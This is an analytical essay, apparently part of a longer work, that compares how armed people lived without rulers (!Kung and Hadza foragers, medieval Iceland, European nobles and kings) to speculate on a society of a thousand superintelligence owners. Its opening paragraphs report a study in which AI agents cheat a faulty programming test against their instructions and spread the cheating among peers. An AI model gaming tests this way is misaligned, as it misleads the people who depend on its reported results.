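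In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents learn from each other to break rules. Across 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. In one experiment, the cheating rate was 7 per cent among agents working alone, 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work, and 94 per cent among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

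Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw one went on to cheat. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but 82 per cent still cheated if the system had already accepted a cheat. Publishing every violation a society finds might therefore teach its machines how to commit more.

Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all the tasks were programming problems. An intent-aligned machine would not have cheated against its owner's instructions. But people who delegate to agents like today's can't assume an agent will keep its promises in a group just because it kept them when tested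 alone.

Cooperation held much better when the rules made it profitable. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximise their own points in four games that reward cheating. In one game, *T* was 3, *R* was 2 and *P* was 1, so cooperation required a weight of at least 0.5 on the future. In the repeated version, the chance of another round was 0.8. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved before and after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

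| Arrangement | Gain achieved at first | Gain after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners whose past behaviour is known | 23–32% | Not measured |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | Nearly 100% |

Selfish agents can therefore learn to cooperate, and competition between them can encourage it. The weak result for changing partners matters for a society of a thousand, where people would often deal with someone they knew only by reputation. Mediators and contracts did best in Tewolde and colleagues' games, but software carried out every plan and payment, nobody could switch it off after signing a contract, and no player could destroy another. Any of the thousand might try to switch off such software.

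## How armed individuals have lived without a ruler

Medieval Icelanders had no ruler to enforce their contracts. Like mobile foragers and many European nobles, they lived among people who could kill them and whom no authority could reliably stop. In one way these groups are a better guide to the thousand than states are, because the people who chose to fight usually risked their own lives.

### Mobile foragers

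Hobbes reasoned that because the weakest person can kill the strongest, people without a ruler live in a state of war. Several anthropologists conclude from the same fact that such people live as equals.

*Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019) compares humans with chimpanzees. A dominant male chimpanzee takes more than his share of food and mates, and the others can do little about it. In several recorded attacks, three or four males fought another for twenty minutes without killing him, whereas one person with a spear can kill a sleeping victim. The anthropologist James Woodburn, whom the paper quotes, thought foragers stayed equal because every man had "the means to kill secretly anyone perceived as a threat". Leaders in such groups have to persuade people because bullying them is too dangerous.

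In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that ordinary members of a group also act together. They gossip about a man who bullies others, then warn him, then shut him out. If he goes on threatening or killing people, the group may choose somebody to kill him, usually a close relative, which makes revenge by his family less likely. Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, recorded how a community killed /Twi, a man who had killed several people. They ambushed him in daylight and shot him with poisoned arrows until he looked "like a porcupine". The women then stabbed his body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

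Living without a ruler is easier when groups are small and people can leave. About a thousand Hadza live in northern Tanzania, and roughly 250 of them still get most of their food by foraging. According to *Status does not predict stress*, their camps average 30 adults, move about every six weeks and often gain or lose members. Thirty adults form only 435 pairs, compared with almost half a million among all thousand Hadza, so everyone in a camp can keep up with everyone else's quarrels.

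Weapons may not be the main reason for this equality. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Richard Wrangham points out that people had sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago, about 100,000 years before the first signs of the social change that others credit to weapons. He thinks planning mattered more, because people who can talk can plan a killing together in secret and carry it out at little risk to themselves.

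Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, explain equality among foragers mostly by self-interest rather than a love of equality. People demand a share of what others have, resist anyone who gains too much status, and move away when they don't like how a group treats them. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* describes an experiment in which Hadza players could give to another player or take from them. The Hadza players evened things out only when they had less than the other player. If that is typical, equality lasts only as long as people with less can take from people with more.

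Foragers kill each other fairly often by modern standards, but researchers disagree on how often. Lee collected accounts of 22 killings over fifty years among about 1,500 !Kung, which is 29 per 100,000 people a year. All 22 happened in the first 35 years, before outside courts and police had much influence, and the rate for that period alone is 42. The higher rate is seven or eight times today's world average, though modern hospitals would have saved some of the victims. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* uses a much higher rate, roughly 200, for killings within chimpanzee groups.

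Other foragers were much more violent. Kim Hill and colleagues found very high rates of killing among the Hiwi of Venezuela. Among the Aché of Paraguay, violence caused more than half of all deaths before peaceful contact with outsiders, though settlers did much of the killing. Baten, Keywood and Wamser cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's figures for 27 stateless societies, where the average rate of violent death was over three times that of Germany or Russia in the early twentieth century. But some of those societies farmed, so they had crops and land to fight over.

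On the other side of the dispute, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 mobile forager societies in 2013. A lone killer was responsible for more than half of them, and most grew out of personal quarrels, accidents or executions, not war. One society, the Tiwi of northern Australia, accounted for 69 of the 148. Because the study counts incidents, it is better evidence of why foragers killed than of how often. The rates are uncertain because the groups are so small. Among 1,500 people, one extra killing every ten years adds nearly 7 to the yearly rate per 100,000.

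Peace within a band also doesn't imply peace between bands. Gintis and colleagues say killings within a group are rare but fighting between groups can cause massive casualties. Everyone in a camp has relatives and hunting partners there, but may have none in the next valley.

In their account, equality gave way after people began to store wealth, mostly in the last 10,000 years. A man with full granaries can feed allies and guards, so his neighbours can no longer kill him in his sleep. Suppose ruling a camp would bring him 20 extra meals a week but require five guards. He would lose if each guard wanted five meals a week, and gain if each wanted three. The change was slow, and states appeared only after at least a thousand years of settled farming.

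Forager equality seems to have lasted a very long time, although the evidence is indirect. Researchers mostly infer how ancient foragers lived from recent ones, who may have lived differently.

### Iceland without a king

Icelanders had farms and livestock, so they show what can happen when armed people do have wealth to fight over. From about 930, a general assembly made their laws and courts heard their cases, but they had no king, army or police. Whoever won a case had to enforce the judgment or find someone else to do it.

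The economist David Friedman gave a favourable account of this system in a 1979 paper, "Private Creation and Enforcement of Law". A victim could transfer a claim to someone else. Suppose a poor farmer is owed 100 ounces of silver for an injury and has a 20 per cent chance of collecting it by himself, while a chieftain with many followers would have a 90 per cent chance. If the chieftain buys the claim for 50 ounces, the farmer gets 50 instead of an expected 20, and the chieftain can expect to make 40. An offender who refused to pay became an outlaw, whom anyone could kill and nobody could lawfully help. Each friend who defended him anyway committed a new offence, so resisting became more and more expensive.

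Chieftains depended on their followers. A farmer could leave one chieftain for another at a fixed time of year, and a chieftain who lost too many followers might have to sell his position, which was private property. People with ties to both sides also had good reason to stop a fight. *The role of arbitration in the settlement* describes householders who mediated because they were friends of one chieftain and friends or relatives of another, and could not support one against the other.

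In *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, Gogłoza (2018) objects that admirers of the system look only at free farmers. At the start of the twelfth century, about 4,560 farmers had full political rights in a population of around 60,000, or roughly one person in thirteen. Labourers counted as followers of whichever chieftain their master had chosen. The law allowed people to castrate or even kill an able-bodied person without a fixed home. Many farmers were tenants, and a tenant whose landlord was a chieftain would have found it hard to leave him. Historians disagree about how many farmers were tenants. One estimate is 2,500 tenancies in the twelfth century, and another is that tenants never made up more than a quarter of farmers.

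Power became concentrated even among the chieftains. The law books put the number of chieftaincies at 39. According to Antonsson, in *History*, a handful of families held most of them by the early thirteenth century, and three men held them all by the late 1250s. A farmer could still change chieftains in theory, but had almost no others to choose from.

Historians disagree about when the decline started. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson thinks there were 50 to 60 chieftaincies until the middle of the eleventh century and that the number then fell steadily. Gunnar Karlsson thinks it stayed between 36 and 39 for most of the period. Jesse Byock's *Viking Age Iceland* (2001) also places the change late, with chieftains unable to take control of whole regions until the late twelfth century. If Sigurðsson is right, Iceland was fairly peaceful for well over a century while its balance of power was disappearing.

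Several things may have helped the strongest families. A church tax introduced in 1096 or 1097 brought money to landowners who controlled churches, though Antonsson doubts that it was the main cause. In 1190 the archbishop in Norway forbade chieftains to hold church office, which may have led ambitious families to concentrate on politics. From about 1220 the leading men also sought support from the king of Norway. *Chiefly Consumption in Commonwealth Iceland* (Durrenberger 1988) describes how chieftains used luxuries to gather followers and allies. A rich chieftain could therefore build a larger following than a poor one.

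The worst fighting in Iceland came after power had become concentrated. Before 1238 the conflicts were fairly small. After that, the main rivals wanted to dominate the whole country, and more than a hundred men died in one day at the battle of Haugsnes in 1246. Having fewer rivals brought each of them closer to ruling everybody, which probably made fighting more tempting. Assuming a fixed yearly chance of attack per person leaves out this effect, and so implies that fewer powerful people would mean fewer attacks.

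Even so, the death toll was not enormous. Friedman counted about 350 people who died in battle or by execution over 52 years of this period. In a population of about 70,000, that is roughly 10 per 100,000 a year, similar to the American murder rate when he was writing. The true rate must have been higher, since his count leaves out ordinary murders and the sagas seldom mention the deaths of labourers. No comparable figure exists for the earlier, calmer centuries.

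The Icelanders accepted the Norwegian king's rule between 1262 and 1264. His new laws banned nearly all private feuds, though some bloody disputes continued in the fourteenth century. The old families did well under the king. When the Icelanders renewed the agreement in 1302, they asked that royal offices in Iceland go to descendants of the chieftains.

### Nobles and kings in Europe

Most European nobles had a king above them, but for centuries many kings could not stop them from fighting each other. Nobles were less evenly matched than foragers. A count had more knights than a baron, though a baron in a good castle could hold out against him for months.

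In *Lifespans of the European Elite, 800–1800*, Cummins (2017) studied family trees covering 115,650 nobles who lived past 20. Few records give a cause of death, so Cummins looked for days on which suspiciously many nobles died. If ten deaths in a year have exact dates, the chance that any two fall on the same day by coincidence is about 12 per cent, so two deaths on one day are probably violent. With 23 deaths, the chance is just over half, so a shared date is not good evidence of violence. The ten most common dates of death in the data were all days of major battles.

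By this method, about 30 per cent of noble men died in battle before 1550, and fewer than 5 per cent afterwards. In medieval England, nobles who reached adulthood lived to about 48 on average. Spread over 28 adult years, a 30 per cent risk is roughly 1 per cent a year, or 1,000 deaths per 100,000 men.

The method misses a noble stabbed at home by a rival, and it can count a shipwreck as a battle. The sample also leans heavily towards England and later centuries, and family trees tend to omit families that died out. A more basic problem is that many of these men died fighting for a king, as at Agincourt, a battle between two kingdoms. The 30 per cent therefore measures how dangerous a warrior's life was, and only partly what happens when nobody can stop private wars.

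Kings had no ruler above them. In *Killing Kings*, Eisner (2011) examined the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22 per cent died violently, including 15 per cent who were murdered. The University of Cambridge, where Eisner works, described murder in this period as a fast way to gain power. Monarchs were murdered at a rate of about 1,000 per 100,000 years of rule, roughly the same as noblemen's yearly risk of dying in battle. The rate fell over time.

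A forager who killed a rival got little from it except safety or revenge, whereas someone who killed a medieval king might get a kingdom. The murder rate for kings was about 24 times the higher figure for the !Kung. The real gap is smaller, since the !Kung figure includes children, whom nobody had much reason to kill. Still, the difference strengthens the case for machines that stop working when their owners die, because otherwise someone might gain the machines by killing their owner.

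Nobles made several attempts to limit private war by agreement. From 989, church councils in France had knights swear not to attack churches, clergy or peasants, in a movement called the Peace of God. The later Truce of God banned fighting on certain days of the week. The oaths relied on religious fear and social pressure, and enforcing them was risky. In 1038 the archbishop of Bourges led a militia of clergy and commoners against nobles who had broken the peace. The militia had some success, then lost a battle in which 700 clergy reportedly died.

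In late medieval Germany, a noble with a grievance could lawfully burn and rob if he declared a feud by letter and waited a few days. His victims were often the other noble's peasants. In 1495, King Maximilian I and the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire banned feuds permanently and set up a court to settle disputes. Knights such as Götz von Berlichingen ignored the ban for years. But in 1523, three princes used artillery to wreck the castle of Franz von Sickingen, a knight who had attacked one of them, and he died of his wounds.

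Most of the fall in battle deaths came between 1500 and 1600, and Cummins points to changes in warfare to explain it. Princes built standing armies with infantry and guns, and nobles, who were still keen on war, became officers who led from the rear. The ban probably explains little of the fall, because it applied only in the Empire and Cummins's sample is mostly from elsewhere.

Artillery also explains some of the shift in power from minor nobles to rich princes, because cannon that could break a castle wall were expensive. Among foragers, bows and spears protected the weak because they were cheap. Whether superintelligence would protect the weak or help the rich depends on whether ordinary owners could afford the best weapons.

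### The three cases compared

| | Mobile foragers | Iceland, about 930–1262 | European nobles and kings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who was roughly equal** | Adult men in a band | Chieftains, and to some extent free farmers | Nobles of similar rank |
| **Deaths per 100,000 a year** | 29–42 among the !Kung, far more in some groups | About 10 in the civil wars, without ordinary murders | About 1,000, for murdered kings and for noble men in battle before 1550 |
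| **Main restraints** | Fear of secret killing, joint punishment, moving away | Lawsuits, mediators, followers who could leave | Castles, oaths, weak kings |
| **How long the balance lasted** | Probably many thousands of years | Two to three centuries | Several centuries, with large inequalities |
| **What ended it** | Stored wealth that paid for guards | A few rich families, then the Norwegian king | Princes with armies and artillery |

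The death rates can't be ranked fairly, because each covers different people and different kinds of death. Still, none of the cases looks like Hobbes's war of everyone against everyone. People farmed, traded and raised children for generations without a strong ruler. But in Iceland and Europe, power eventually passed to a few people. The foragers stayed the most equal, and they had almost nothing worth seizing.

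All three balances also left some people out. Icelandic labourers and German peasants had little say in the quarrels that ruined them, and people without a superintelligence might have no more say in theirs.

### What very large capability would change

Foragers, chieftains and nobles all needed allies, but the thousand would need them much less. A chieftain who treated his farmers badly could lose them, but an intent-aligned machine never leaves its owner. The forager in the earlier example could not support five guards, while one of the thousand would get a much better guard at almost no cost. This would make it easier for someone to seize power, though the others would have guards too. It would also leave fewer people like the Icelandic householders, who stopped fights because they depended on both sides. However, the thousand could stay neutral more easily, which would help keep the peace.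 In Iceland, people without a patron had little protection, so they were drawn into other people's quarrels.

Moving away to avoid conflict would still partly work. A Hadza hunter who walks for a day is out of range of every bow in his old camp. The thousand could travel much farther, but their weapons would also reach much farther. Distance would still prevent quarrels that grow out of daily contact, which is how many forager killings began. It would do little against someone bent on conquest. It could also cause suspicion, because others might not know whether a neighbour who disappeared behind the moon wanted quiet or was building an army.

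Whether neighbours could still kill a bully together depends on the technology. *Early Humans’ Egalitarian Politics* describes handheld weapons as creating a balance of deterrence in which nobody can impose his will without enough supporters. If people had shields that no group could break, an aggressive person would have nothing to fear from his neighbours, and power could concentrate more easily. If attack stayed easy, the neighbours could still kill him, but at far greater risk to themselves. Gintis and colleagues note that even an outnumbered forager can hurt his attackers. If /Twi had owned a machine that would release a plague when he died, the !Kung would probably have had to tolerate him.

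No forager or noble could kill everyone. If individuals could, because attack had the advantage, catastrophe would be much more likely. At the higher !Kung rate, a society of a thousand people would have one killing about every 2.4 years. The !Kung could survive that because each killing usually took one life. If each one killed everybody, the society would last 2.4 years on average, or about five weeks at the rate for medieval kings.

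These figures are too pessimistic, because most killers want one particular person dead. If only one killing in a thousand grew to destroy everyone, a society as violent as the !Kung would last about 2,400 years on average, and one as violent as medieval kings about a century. People might also become more careful once a quarrel could kill everyone, as nuclear states seem to have done. But jealous or drunk people have often killed despite having much to lose, and killings could be more frequent than among foragers, whose arrows sometimes missed.
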